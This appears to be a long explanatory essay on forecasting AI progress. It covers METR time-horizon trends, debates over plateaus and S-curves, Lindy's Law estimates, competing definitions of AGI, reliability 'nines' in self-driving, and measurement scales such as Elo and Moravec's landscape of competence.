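A few weeks before the Wharton preprint, Ajeya Cotra forecast a 24-hour horizon for the end of 2026 without assuming any ceiling. By February, with ten months still to go, METR had measured Opus 4.6 at half that horizon, only slightly below her 20th percentile of 15 hours.

The forecast looked too low given a time horizon of 12 hours in late February. If the horizon kept doubling every 196 days, the long-run rate, it would reach about 36 hours by the end of December, close to her 80th percentile of 40. At the rate METR had measured for models since 2024, a doubling every 89 days, it would reach almost 140 hours.

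Cotra didn't take the 12-hour figure literally, and also looked at the individual tasks. METR had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. She raised her guess for the end of the year to more than 100 hours. If the November figure of about 40 hours is comparable, her first forecast was too low and her second may be too high.

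Cotra also suggested that the horizon might never level off, because most long projects may be bundles of shorter ones, just as a test of 100 sums is really 100 tasks of 30 seconds each. An hour of debugging is almost impossible to split among several people, but a month-long project divides fairly well, and people always divide projects that take years. If most long projects can be split this way, an AI that can reliably do 80 hours of work, and hand over cleanly to copies of itself, could keep making progress on projects of any size. Cotra doubts this will fully work, because splitting up a six-month project that cleanly might itself take two months.

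If she is even partly right, the time horizon could rise steeply after a modest gain in ability. This is the opposite defect to that of a percentage score, which flattens while ability keeps growing. A forecaster who sees no plateau in METR's chart should therefore be careful about concluding that the underlying skill has not plateaued.

### Walls since 2022

In March 2022 the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus published an essay called "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall". OpenAI released GPT-4 a year later, and the essay became a standard example of a failed forecast. The title was wrong about how much more AI would be able to do, but Marcus's main complaint was that deep learning systems were unreliable and did not really understand what they processed. Better test scores don't settle that, and AI models still make mistakes that a careful person wouldn't.

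*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a forum essay from about 2023, made a more detailed case. It listed five limits: computing power, algorithms, training data, the pace of scientific experiments and the unpredictability of the world. It argued that AI would run into them "quite soon", at roughly the level of a very intelligent person who knew everything humans know. It also argued that anyone who predicts exponential growth has to claim that there are no limits, because one is enough to stop it.

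One limit is enough to stop growth eventually, but a forecast of three more years of growth requires only that no limit stop it in that time. A shortage of one input also matters less if developers can replace it with another. The essay said that chips were improving more slowly, but companies could compensate by buying more. It also said that AI had already used much of the internet's text, and that learning from simulation worked only in games such as chess and Go, where a computer can generate and score endless practice. Mathematics and programming turned out to be similar, because a computer can check a proof or run code. Newsroom America reports that reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and gets rewarded for success, has driven the gains in both.

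One reader of the essay agreed that AI would follow an S-curve but expected it to level off far above human ability. The reader pointed out that people learn from much less data than AI models do, so better algorithms must be possible. The author conceded that the argument about algorithms was the weakest of the essay's five. Their disagreement was about the curve's ceiling, which can't be determined from early data.

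Talk of a wall returned in November 2024, when news outlets reported that OpenAI's next large model was a smaller improvement than its predecessors. Ilya Sutskever, an OpenAI co-founder who had left the company, said that gains from scaling up pre-training, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, had levelled off. In the Wharton model, the inflection in base ability falls in the same month. But o1-preview had been out for two months by then, and reasoning was already driving progress. The reports may well have been right about pre-training, but a forecaster who applied them to AI as a whole would have missed the next S-curve.

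Some forecasters instead expected too much progress. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for very fast progress in 2025, which might have brought an eight-hour horizon by August. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours. He concluded that progress had been somewhat faster than usual, without any very large jumps. A model can disappoint people who expected a leap and still be on the trend line, so disappointment at a launch is poor evidence of a plateau.

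### "All exponentials become sigmoids"

The blogger Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, responded to the general argument in Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*. He accepts that every exponential eventually turns into an S-curve, as when an epidemic slows down after infecting most of the people it can reach. But he objects to assuming that growth will start to slow just when somebody happens to be looking at the graph.

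He gives three cases. The International Energy Agency's annual outlook repeatedly projected that new solar installations would level off, but they kept growing. The United Nations repeatedly predicted that the decline in countries' falling birth rates would ease, but it continued. He says the decline may finally have stopped in South Korea, but not yet in Colombia or Chile. His third case is the Wharton curve, and Opus 4.6 is far above it.

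These cases show that experts can call a plateau too early many times in a row, but Alexander picked them because the calls were wrong, so they can't be used to estimate how often such calls are wrong. One could just as easily list people who missed a real slowdown, such as von Foerster, whose population curve kept rising after actual growth had begun to slow. Alexander admits that people who extrapolate too far are also easy to criticize.

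Alexander's better point is that anyone who says AI will stop short of a dangerous level should have a model that covers things like data-centre construction and algorithmic progress. The best way to predict a bend in a growth curve is to understand the process behind it, as epidemiologists do when they know how fast a disease spreads and how many people can still catch it. Without such a model, he says, sceptics should fall back on a rule for cases of complete ignorance.

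### Where the 22% comes from

Under Lindy's Law, something of unknown lifespan will probably last about as long again as it has lasted already. Alexander illustrates this with geysers. If a geyser last erupted ten minutes ago, an eruption within the hour is quite likely. If it last erupted 100,000 years ago, one is very unlikely, because you would have to have arrived at the very end of a long wait.

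To turn this into a formula, suppose a trend has lasted a years and we are looking at it at a random moment in its life. The fraction of its life that has passed, u, is then equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and its total lifespan is a/u. The trend ends within the next x years if a/u is less than a + x, which means that u is greater than a/(a + x). The probability of that is

1 − a/(a + x) = x/(a + x)

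Alexander counts the current era of AI from 2019, so a is 7, and the chance that the trend ends within two years is 2/9, or 22%. Setting x equal to a gives a probability of one half, so the median forecast is another seven years. The formula gives an infinite mean for the remaining life, so Alexander must mean the median when he writes that a process continues "on average" for as long as it already has.

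The 90% range is wide, from a nineteenth of the trend's age to nineteen times its age, or about four months to 133 years. It also depends heavily on when we say the trend began.

| When the trend began | Age in 2026 | Chance that it ends within two years |
|---|---|---|
| 1956, the workshop that founded AI as a field | 70 years | 3% |
| 2012, deep learning's breakthrough in image recognition | 14 years | 13% |
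| 2018, OpenAI's first GPT model | 8 years | 20% |
| 2019, Alexander's choice | 7 years | 22% |
| 2024, the first reasoning models | 2 years | 50% |
| October 2025, when the pace picked up at Anthropic | about 1 year | 67% |

Alexander calls the choice of 2019 somewhat arbitrary, and his own wording implies that the count should start when the trend last changed shape. That seems to have been around 2024, since METR's doubling time is 196 days for models since 2019 but only 89 days for models since 2024. Starting in 2024 favours the 50% figure over the 22% one. But the 2024 change was a speed-up and the next one could be too, so neither figure is the probability of a plateau.

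The rule also assumes that we are observing the trend at a random moment, which is doubtful. People start asking how long a trend will last when it becomes famous, and that may happen near its peak. A visitor who comes to a geyser because a crowd has gathered can't assume, as a chance passerby could, that they arrived at a random time. Alexander himself says he doesn't know what the distribution behind his 22% would mean for AI. The rule is useful mainly as a check on someone who is sure that progress will end next year, or sure that it won't.

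### Trends that did end

Alexander also describes how aircraft speed stopped progressing from one S-curve to the next. Speed records rose through three or four generations of engines, with a new generation taking over when the old one reached its limits. The last generation topped out at about 3,500 kilometres per hour, and nobody had enough reason to pay for another. The record has stood since 1976. Powered flight was 73 years old by then, so a forecast based on Lindy's Law would have put the chance of record-breaking ending within two years at less than 3%. Somebody who knew about engines and defence budgets could have made a much better forecast.

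Nails followed a similar path. From the late eighteenth century to the middle of the twentieth, American manufacturers moved from hand forging to machines that cut nails from iron sheets, and then to machines that made them from steel wire. The price, adjusted for inflation, fell by more than 90%. After that no comparable method appeared, and nails have become slightly more expensive, although their price had not reached any physical limit.

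In both cases, it was easier to foresee that the existing method would reach a limit than that no new method would replace it. For aircraft, no replacement took over largely because flying faster was possible but not worth the cost. AI developers now have far stronger incentives, and according to Mowshowitz, METR found no strong diminishing returns at Anthropic.

Progress could still slow in some kinds of work before others. Reinforcement learning is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, as when a researcher chooses a new direction, so progress there may depend on a method that doesn't exist yet. Everyday work may also improve more slowly than test results. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) finds that OpenAI's time horizon on its internal tasks, at 80% success, grew far more slowly from June to October than extrapolations of METR's chart implied.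 That record covers only four months, and it shows slow growth rather than a plateau. But if the internal horizon stopped rising while METR's kept doubling, today's methods would have reached a ceiling on real work that METR's chart, which is based on checkable tasks, would not show.

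## General intelligence as an ideal that is approached but never reached

Some people expect AI to keep improving but doubt it will ever reach artificial general intelligence (AGI). They treat AGI as an ideal, like perfect health, and describe it as a mathematical limit, a horizon or a pole star. These comparisons imply different things about how far AI has left to go.

An ideal that is never reached can resemble a mathematical limit, a horizon or a pole star, but only the limit gives a forecaster something to calculate. The sequence 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on never reaches its limit of zero, but the distance to it keeps shrinking. If AGI is like a horizon, progress never brings it closer. An adult standing on a beach sees the horizon nearly five kilometres away, and it is just as far away after an hour's walk. If AGI is like a pole star, there is nothing to forecast, because sailors who steer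 by the star care only about its direction and never expect to arrive there.

People who call AGI unreachable may define it as perfection, change the definition whenever AI meets it, or believe that current research does not lead to it.

### An agent that nobody can build

The clearest example of general intelligence as an ideal is AIXI, a theoretical agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2000. AIXI starts with every world that a computer program could generate and gives more weight to worlds with shorter programs. It rules out worlds that conflict with its observations, then takes the action with the highest expected reward across those that remain.

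Hutter and Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, built a measure of intelligence on the same idea. As the writer Jasmine Sun recounts in *agi (disambiguation)*, they characterised intelligence as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

where π is the agent, V(π, μ) is the reward it can expect in world μ, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates that world. The sum covers all computable worlds, and each extra bit halves a world's weight. AIXI gets the highest possible score.

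No computer can run AIXI. Finding the shortest program that generates a world requires knowing which programs eventually stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can determine this for every program. Engineers can only approximate AIXI, and in 2011 one approximation learned noughts and crosses and a simplified Pac-Man from scratch.

Nobody can build AIXI, but people fall short of it too, so AI could surpass people without reaching it. No computer plays chess perfectly, yet computers have beaten the world's best players for about twenty years.

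### Goalposts that move both ways

The "AI effect" is people's habit of no longer counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. Musser writes in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that after each advance, such as programs that won at chess and Go, the field redrew the boundary between people and machines to keep them apart. If people always do this, they will never count AI as intelligent, however capable it becomes.

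Changing the standard can be reasonable. Many people once expected a machine would need broad reasoning to play chess well. Deep Blue won largely by searching huge numbers of positions, which showed that chess was a poor test of broad reasoning. A forecaster should be more suspicious of someone who raises a standard after AI meets it but can't say what was wrong with the old one.

People also lower the standard. Musser thinks the leading AI companies are now trying to erase the boundary, and Sun finds that definitions of AGI have drifted over half a century towards what can be measured and achieved. The horizon is a poor comparison for this history because a horizon never comes closer.

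### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus compared early AI research to climbing a tree to reach the moon. The climber rises steadily and can measure the progress accurately, but can't go higher than the top of the tree. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, an early researcher in machine translation, described a related mistake, the first-step fallacy, which is to assume that a machine that does something badly is most of the way to doing it well.

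In 1960 Bar-Hillel argued that no program could reliably translate "The box was in the pen". The translator has to know that a box fits in a child's playpen but not in a writing pen, and he thought it hopeless to give computers that much general knowledge. He was right about the methods of his day, and good machine translation took decades. But today's language models translate the sentence easily, because researchers found another method.

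If AI developers are climbing a tree to reach the moon, some necessary ability should stay flat while overall scores rise. Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) found one candidate in *A Definition of AGI*. They scored GPT-4 and GPT-5 on ten cognitive abilities, and the total rose from 27% to 57%, but both models scored zero on storing new long-term memories. Developers compensate by letting models take in very long texts at once, which Hendrycks and colleagues argued fails on tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. A year later, models were finishing METR tasks that take people about a work week. The workaround may therefore work on longer tasks than they expected, though METR's tasks need less background than most jobs.

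Work in the real world is a harder test. 虎嗅网's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology site, describes a San Francisco shop run by an AI that fell behind on rent, approved staff leave carelessly and lost $62,000 in four months. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* treats the gap between clean and messy tasks as one of the four biggest open questions in forecasting AGI. One unprofitable shop can't settle that question, but Dreyfus's comparison would fit if newer models kept failing at such work in the same ways while their test scores rose.

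### Every threshold short of perfection

In mathematics, a quantity that approaches a limit eventually comes within any margin of it, however small, and stays there. Anyone who says that AI approaches perfection in this sense therefore concedes that it will cross every threshold short of perfection, and leaves open only when it will do so.

Suppose a system's error rate starts at E₀ and halves every h months. After t months it is

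E = E₀ × 2^(−t/h)

which is never zero. It falls to a threshold θ after

t = h × log₂(E₀/θ)

months. The table starts from an error rate of 10%. Its last column gives the number of steps the system can complete in a row with a 50% chance of making no mistake, if every step is equally likely to fail.

| Error rate | Halvings needed | Time if h is 6 months | Time if h is 12 months | Steps in a row at even odds |
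|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0 | now | now | 7 |
| 1% | 3.3 | 1.7 years | 3.3 years | 69 |
| 0.1% | 6.6 | 3.3 years | 6.6 years | 693 |
| 0.01% | 10.0 | 5.0 years | 10.0 years | 6,931 |
| 0 | unlimited | never | never | unlimited |

Each tenfold cut in errors takes the same time. Progress therefore looks exponential on a chart of the last column, but seems to fade on a chart of the error rate as the curve flattens towards zero. Improving from 99% to 99.9% accuracy lets the system work about ten times as long before it is likely to make an error, even though the gain sounds trivial.

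### When the dates fail

These dates are wrong if the error rate has a floor above the threshold. With a floor F, the formula becomes

E = F + (E₀ − F) × 2^(−t/h)

If the floor F is 0.5% and the error above it halves every six months, the system takes 25 months to reach 1% instead of 20, and it never reaches 0.1%. The floor is hard to detect in early data, as is the ceiling of an S-curve. After a year the error rate is 2.9%, compared with 2.5% if there were no floor.

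Some floors on the error rate come from flaws in the test. If half a per cent of the official answers are wrong, even a perfect system will appear to make mistakes. Other floors come from the task itself, as when the instructions are too vague for anyone to be sure of following them. Both kinds limit people as well, so they may not stop AI from matching human performance.

The dates will also be wrong if each improvement costs more than the last and developers stop increasing their spending. Suppose errors fall in inverse proportion to the square root of all the computing power ever used, so a tenfold cut requires a hundred times as much. If the total grows fourfold every year, errors halve every year and the dates hold. If the amount used each year then stays level, the next tenfold cut takes about 130 years. A steady fall in errors can therefore depend on exponential growth in computing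 power, and it may be of little use for predicting what happens once that growth stops.

### The march of nines

Engineers often count reliability in nines. A system that works 90% of the time has one nine, and one that works 99% has two. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told Patel in October 2025 that progress in self-driving is a "march of nines" in which "every single nine is the same amount of work". If he is right, a demonstration that works 90% of the time is only a fifth of the work on a product that needs five nines, and assuming from it that the product is nearly finished would be an example of the first-step fallacy.

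Karpathy thought Tesla had gained two or three nines in his five years there, though he wasn't sure. That would mean each nine took 20 to 30 months, with errors halving every six to nine months.

Self-driving cars show how long the approach can take. In 1986, Carnegie Mellon University demonstrated a truck that drove itself on roads. Around 2014, Karpathy had a faultless ride around Palo Alto in a car from what is now Waymo, and thought a product was close. Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By September 2026, it served the public in 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Bloomberg's estimates for each city add up to more than 3,500 cars (relayed in Herger 2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*). In October, the company added nearly 250 square miles of coverage within a week (Lambert 2026, *Waymo adds nearly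 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

Whether the cars are still gaining nines depends on what counts as a failure. In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) analyses data that Waymo reported to California's regulator. From July to September, its cars had 6.0 collisions per million miles, counting even the lightest contact. This was the lowest rate in seven quarters and about 40% below the quarter before. But the cars still needed help from remote staff 4.9 times per thousand miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter. Karpathy had suspected something like this in 2025, when he said of such cars that "we haven't actually removed the person".

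Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes autonomous vehicles as having reached mass-scale deployment. Karpathy told Patel that self-driving was "not even near done", because to him it means driving on such a scale that people no longer need a licence. Much of this disagreement is about the threshold, although the fleet has also grown since he spoke. In 2014 it would have been a mistake to expect either that robotaxis would be everywhere within a few years or that they would never carry paying passengers.

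Other uses of AI may need fewer nines of reliability. Karpathy thinks that serious software resembles driving, because one mistake can expose millions of people's personal data, but that a lot of casual programming with AI does not. Patel objected that self-driving teams spent years on perception and common sense, which today's general models already have, and that another copy of a model costs far less than another car. Karpathy accepted the point about cost but doubted how much common sense the models already have.

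We can make a rough estimate for office work. In September, before METR published results on its longer tasks, 虎嗅网 reported that GPT-6 Astra could handle tasks of about 12 hours with 50% reliability, but only 70 minutes with 80%. If success falls off along the kind of curve METR fits, each extra nine of reliability shortens the tasks it can handle about fiftyfold. With task length doubling every 3.6 months, AI would need about 20 months to regain that length, which is close to Karpathy's pace at Tesla. This extends a curve through two points well beyond the data, so it only illustrates how progress at high reliability could lag behind the headline 50% figure.

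### Can anyone reach AGI?

When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, said "Welcome to the AGI era". Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said AGI had arrived. 吴 (2026) points out in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？* that shortly before the release, Sam Altman had called AGI an extremely vague term. But according to 虎嗅网, another OpenAI executive put progress towards AGI at 80%, and a third expected to reach it by the end of the year. 钛媒体's *OpenAI 称年底实现 AGI* reports that the year-end date was for an internal system.

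The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) finds that neither Brockman nor Huang gave a definition of AGI or a test for it, and that no test is generally accepted. On ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system in unfamiliar environments without instructions, Astra scored 62.7% with the standard setup and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. The test's makers had warned that even a near-perfect score would not prove AGI.

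OpenAI has moved from treating AGI as a threshold to treating it as a guiding ideal. Its agreement with Microsoft once tied certain rights to AGI, reportedly defined as AI able to earn $100 billion in profit. Financial records could show when AI met that definition, but Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone also made billions without being intelligent. The two companies have since replaced the AGI clause with a fixed term. When a reporter asked Brockman whether he was formally declaring AGI, he replied that the word was no longer linked to the agreement and was now more of a spiritual concept, 虎嗅网 reports.

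Sun had already argued that AGI is "an ambition and an aspiration" more than a technical milestone. Her prediction, which describes September 2026 fairly well, was that some company would declare AGI, people would argue online about whether it counted, and the world would look much as it had the day before.

In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones (2026) tested the claim that AI is already AGI because it outperforms a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It failed under definitions based on human psychology or on how efficiently a system learns new skills, and economic definitions gave no clear answer. He chose and scored the definitions himself, so others might score them differently.

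Definitions also change forecasts. Aguilera Briones cites survey results in which experts' median date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people was 2047, while their median for the full automation of labour was 2116. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so much of the 69-year gap must come from the wording. The forecasting site Metaculus has run two questions about general AI with different rules for deciding whether it has arrived. One requires a system to pass a kind of Turing test, do well on a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. The other requires it to assemble a complicated model car, so the answer depends on robotics.

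### What a fixed definition settles

Psychologists have long had a definition of general intelligence, but *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) finds that AI researchers have mostly debated general intelligence without using it. Hendrycks and colleagues are an exception. They define AGI as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an educated person, and they use a standard theory of human abilities to choose ten to test. Each ability counts for 10% of the score, and 100% means AGI. AI can reach this standard in principle, because it describes a highly proficient person rather than a perfect mind.

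Even with this definition, forecasting a date requires assuming a growth curve. The score rose by 30 points in the 29 months between GPT-4 and GPT-5. At that pace it would reach 95% in the autumn of 2028 and 100% in early 2029. But the shortfall also shrank from 73 points to 43, or by about 41%. If it keeps shrinking by that proportion every 29 months, the score reaches 95% in mid-2035 and never reaches 100%. Two scores aren't enough to determine which curve is right, so theion that the score will never reach 100% rests entirely on the choice of curve.

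The total score can also hide a severe weakness. A system could score 90% while remembering nothing new, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia. If we multiplied the ten scores instead of adding them, GPT-5 would get zero, because it scored zero on at least one ability. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend reporting all ten scores. A forecaster could then predict when each ability will arrive, and would notice if one wasn't improving.

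### Effects that arrive before the ideal

Treating AGI as an ideal is useful when people argue over a single arrival day. Self-driving never had a single arrival day, and AI is likely to become reliable enough for different jobs in different years. Bauschard (2026), in *Did AGI Arrive Yesterday?*, similarly interprets Brockman's "AGI era" as a claim about history. He notes that the smartphone era began before phones had all of today's features.

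The framing misleads when people infer that the effects of AGI must also stay out of reach. An employer whose workers make a mistake in one task out of a hundred doesn't need AI that makes none. Bauschard argues that AI could make the assumptions behind schooling obsolete before it meets every definition of AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues list several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including systems that can engineer a pandemic pathogen, attack critical infrastructure or conduct AI research without people. A forecaster can define a threshold for each and estimate its date without deciding what general intelligence is.

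## Distance, height and rising water: pictures that need a scale

Saying that AI is halfway to human level treats progress as a journey. "Halfway" is useful on a road because every kilometre is the same length. A car that covers half the distance in three hours at a steady speed needs three more. Abilities have no such standard unit, so a forecaster has to choose one, and the choice can move the predicted arrival date by centuries.

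In *AI Progress Estimate* (2012), the economist Robin Hanson guessed that AI had come 5 to 10% of the distance to human-level abilities in the previous twenty years, at least in the areas he knew best. He had noticed no acceleration. At a constant pace, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* lists answers he collected from other researchers, including 5% from Melanie Mitchell for analogical reasoning.

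This arithmetic assumes a constant speed. If the distance covered doubled every five years instead, getting from 5% to 100% would take 4.3 doublings, or about 22 years, compared with 380 by Hanson's method. AI Impacts' *Are AI surveys seeing the inside view?* suggests that researchers may have expected the fraction to grow exponentially without thinking of that as acceleration.

AI Impacts' *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI* (human-level AI) reports that 44% of those who answered the question in Hanson's survey said progress was speeding up, as did 67% in a larger 2016 survey. Extrapolating at a constant rate gave 372 years to human-level AI using Hanson's survey and 36 using the larger one.

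### One chess record, two speeds

Chess has a better scale than most skills, and even there "halfway" has no fixed meaning. Under the Elo formula given earlier, a lead of D points makes the odds 10^(D/400) to 1 in the stronger player's favour. We can therefore give a player with rating R a strength of

s = 10^(R/400)

so that the odds between two players are the ratio of their strengths. Elo is the logarithm of strength. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out, chess programs have improved roughly linearly in Elo, which means that they have improved exponentially in strength.

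According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020), human Elo ratings run from about 800 for a beginner to a record of 2,882, and programs took about 49 years to cross that range. The table assumes that programs gained the same number of Elo points every year and sets a beginner's strength at 1.

| Year | Elo | Strength | Distance covered in Elo | Distance covered in strength |
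|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 12.25 | 1,321 | 20 | 25% | 0.01% |
| 24.5 | 1,841 | 400 | 50% | 0.25% |
| 36.75 | 2,362 | 8,000 | 75% | 5% |
| 46 | 2,755 | 77,000 | 94% | 48% |
| 49 | 2,882 | 160,000 | 100% | 100% |

Halfway through, a forecaster using Hanson's method would have predicted another 24.5 years from the Elo ratings and almost ten thousand from the strengths. Neither unit is the true one, and Elo works better here only because progress happened to be steady in Elo, which nobody could have known in advance. The date a program first beats the world champion is the same in both units, which is a good reason to forecast thresholds instead of fractions.

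The same ambiguity affects broader measures. Epoch AI reports that the best reasoning models have gained a steady 14 points a year on its capabilities index since September 2024. METR's time horizon grew exponentially over the same period. People who disagree about whether recent progress is linear or exponential may therefore be describing the same models.

### The ceiling in chess

In *Is Intelligence Asymptotic?*, the novelist Hugh Howey uses chess to argue that intelligence may flatten out. He writes that the top engines' improvement slowed near an asymptote somewhere above 3,500 Elo, while the best human players seem to be stuck around 3,000. He expects AI in general to meet a limit "at some multiple beyond us".

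The slowdown may have more to do with chess than with intelligence. Most experts believe a perfectly played game ends in a draw. If they are right, engines draw more games as they approach perfection, and their ratings bunch together. If a perfect player won 2% of its games against today's best engine and drew the rest, its expected score would be 51%, which corresponds to a lead of only 7 Elo points.

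Draughts programs passed the best people in 1994 and achieved perfect play in 2007, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human range in English draughts* (2020). They have reached a ceiling, but only if we measure results against perfect play. AI Impacts notes that a program could still get better at beating imperfect opponents.

Howey's "multiple" also needs a scale with a meaningful zero, which Elo lacks. An engine's rating of 3,500 is 17% higher than a rating of 3,000. Adding 10,000 points to everybody's rating would leave the predicted results unchanged but make the engine's rating only 4% higher. Measured by the ratio of expected scores, the engine is about 18 times as good. Howey is right that physical limits exist, such as the speed of light, but chess ratings can't show how far above human ability the limits on intelligence lie.

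### A ruler with a flat stretch

METR's chart may have the same trouble even though it uses a familiar unit, the hour, because its method assumes that each doubling of the time a task takes people makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026 the statisticians Drew Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption on METR's 228 tasks and the results of 26 AI systems.

In METR's formula, the logarithm of a system's odds of success on a task is

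α − β log₂ t

where t is the human time, α reflects the system's ability and β sets how quickly success falls off. Nguyen and Fithian replaced log₂ t with f(log₂ t), where f can be any smooth curve that never falls, and let the data determine its shape. It came out close to a straight line, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. On average, a task that takes people half an hour is hardly more difficult for AI than one that takes them two minutes. This is why the step from 3 minutes to 30 is so much easier than the next tenfold step, to 5 hours.

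The new curve predicted held-out results better than the straight line did on all twelve of the statisticians' measures. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and the new curve moved some of those horizons outside METR's original error ranges. The two methods give nearly the same horizons for the strongest systems.

The trend over time still holds. The calculation does not use release dates, and Nguyen and Fithian say that they do not challenge the exponential growth. Their measure of each system's ability, α, works much like an Elo rating, with tasks in place of opponents. When they rescaled α and plotted it, the points almost coincided with METR's horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability but a less reliable guide to how long a task each system could handle.

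Forecasts of longer horizons are less reliable because the available tasks only went up to about 30 hours, and difficulty may not keep rising in a straight line after that. If difficulty barely rises between week-long and month-long tasks, a small gain in ability would move the horizon from a week to a month very quickly. If it rises steeply, the horizon could stall while AI kept improving. The estimate that the horizon will reach a month around the middle of 2027 is based on counting doublings, so it depends on the next two being about as hard as the last two.

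### Water over a landscape

The roboticist Hans Moravec used height to picture AI progress, where others use distance. In a passage from 1997, which *AI: The Great Flood* reproduces, he imagined a "landscape of human competence". Arithmetic and rote memorisation lie in the lowlands, chess and theorem proving in the foothills, and locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction on the peaks. Advancing computer performance is water slowly flooding the land. Moravec thought the water had reached the foothills and would cover the peaks within another half century, by about 2047.

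The heights represent how difficult tasks are for computers. People are good at skills that long mattered for survival, so walking across a room feels easier to us than long division, though walking is much harder to program.

If Moravec's landscape is accurate, tasks have a fixed order, and a system that can do a high one can do all the lower ones. The water in his picture also rises gradually, so the tasks AI will master next are those just above the shoreline. Moravec named his peaks in advance, so we can check them against what happened. If we instead worked out each task's height from when AI mastered it, the order would fit any outcome.

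Moravec seems to have placed conversation too high. Huxiu's *40年前他最早预测对了AI的发展，最近他终于又说话了* (2026), a Chinese account of a recent interview, reports that he considers AI broadly on the path he predicted. But he had expected programmers to build advanced AI from modules with specified functions, and he was surprised that neural networks, which develop their abilities from data, could pass the Turing test so soon. Moravec saw the water reaching theorem proving in the 1990s, but the famous problems that Jack Clark listed in October 2026 remained unsolved for about three more decades, so theorem proving has no single height.

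People now call AI's uneven abilities the jagged frontier. A model may solve a research problem in mathematics and then fail at something most adults find easy. This unevenness is consistent with Moravec's picture, because water rising over rough ground has a jagged shoreline. His picture fails if the water isn't level, meaning that chess is easier than driving for one system but harder for another.

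There is some evidence of that, but the differences are small. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) compares how Anthropic's models score in those domains with their overall scores on the index. For Opus 4.6 and 4.7, the mathematics score is within one point of the overall score, which is less than a month of progress at 14 points a year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* also reports that benchmark scores correlate well even across domains. A single water level therefore describes benchmark results fairly well. But these results compare AI models only with each other, so they can't reveal a peak that is beyond all of them.

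### Crashing waves and rising tides

Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) studied a separate question, how gradually the water rises, in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*. The team, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had 41 language models attempt more than 6,000 tasks from the US government's catalogue of what people do in their jobs. People with experience of the work rated the answers over 60,000 times, on a scale where 7 out of 9 means a manager could use the answer without edits.

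In a crashing wave, models fail at nearly all tasks of a given length and soon afterwards succeed at nearly all of them, while in a rising tide, success improves a little everywhere. The results looked like a rising tide. Models met the standard on 60% of tasks overall, ranging from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in the paperwork and other text-based parts of installation and repair. Starting from a 60% success rate, making a task ten times as long lowered success by only 6.6 percentage points. The slope in METR's data is four times as steep, so the same increase in length would lower a 60% success rate to about 34%.

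These slopes imply different amounts of warning. At the pace Mertens and colleagues measured, success on tasks of a fixed length would take almost eight years to rise from 20% to 80%. With METR's slope and a horizon that doubles every 89 days, it would take about two years, which is still more gradual than the image of a breaking wave suggests.

The study also gives two very different speeds for the same progress. The length of task that models could do at a given success rate doubled every 2.7 months, while their failure rates took 2.2 to 2.8 years to halve. Both figures are correct, because when success barely depends on task length, a slight improvement in success is equivalent to a very large increase in length. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by the success rate. If the trend continues, success on most of these tasks will reach 88 to 97% by 2030, which they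 regard as a fast scenario because growth in computing power may slow.

The tide may look smoother than it is because of how the study chose its tasks. Mertens and colleagues used GPT-4 to select tasks on which a language model could save at least 10% of the time the task takes. Every task had to fit into a single prompt, and they asked for answers of no more than 700 words. A week-long task that fits those limits probably doesn't require the long chains of actions that METR's tasks do. Mertens and colleagues think the kind of task explains much of the difference from METR's results, since METR's software tasks have more definite right answers. They also considered errors in the reported task lengths, but these would have to be implausibly large to explain the difference.

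### From the village idiot to Einstein

Yudkowsky has argued that people overestimate the gap in intelligence between the village idiot and Einstein because they spend their lives comparing people with each other. The two are close together on a scale that also includes mice and chimpanzees. AI that moved steadily along that scale would spend years below human level and then pass from village idiot to Einstein in very little time.

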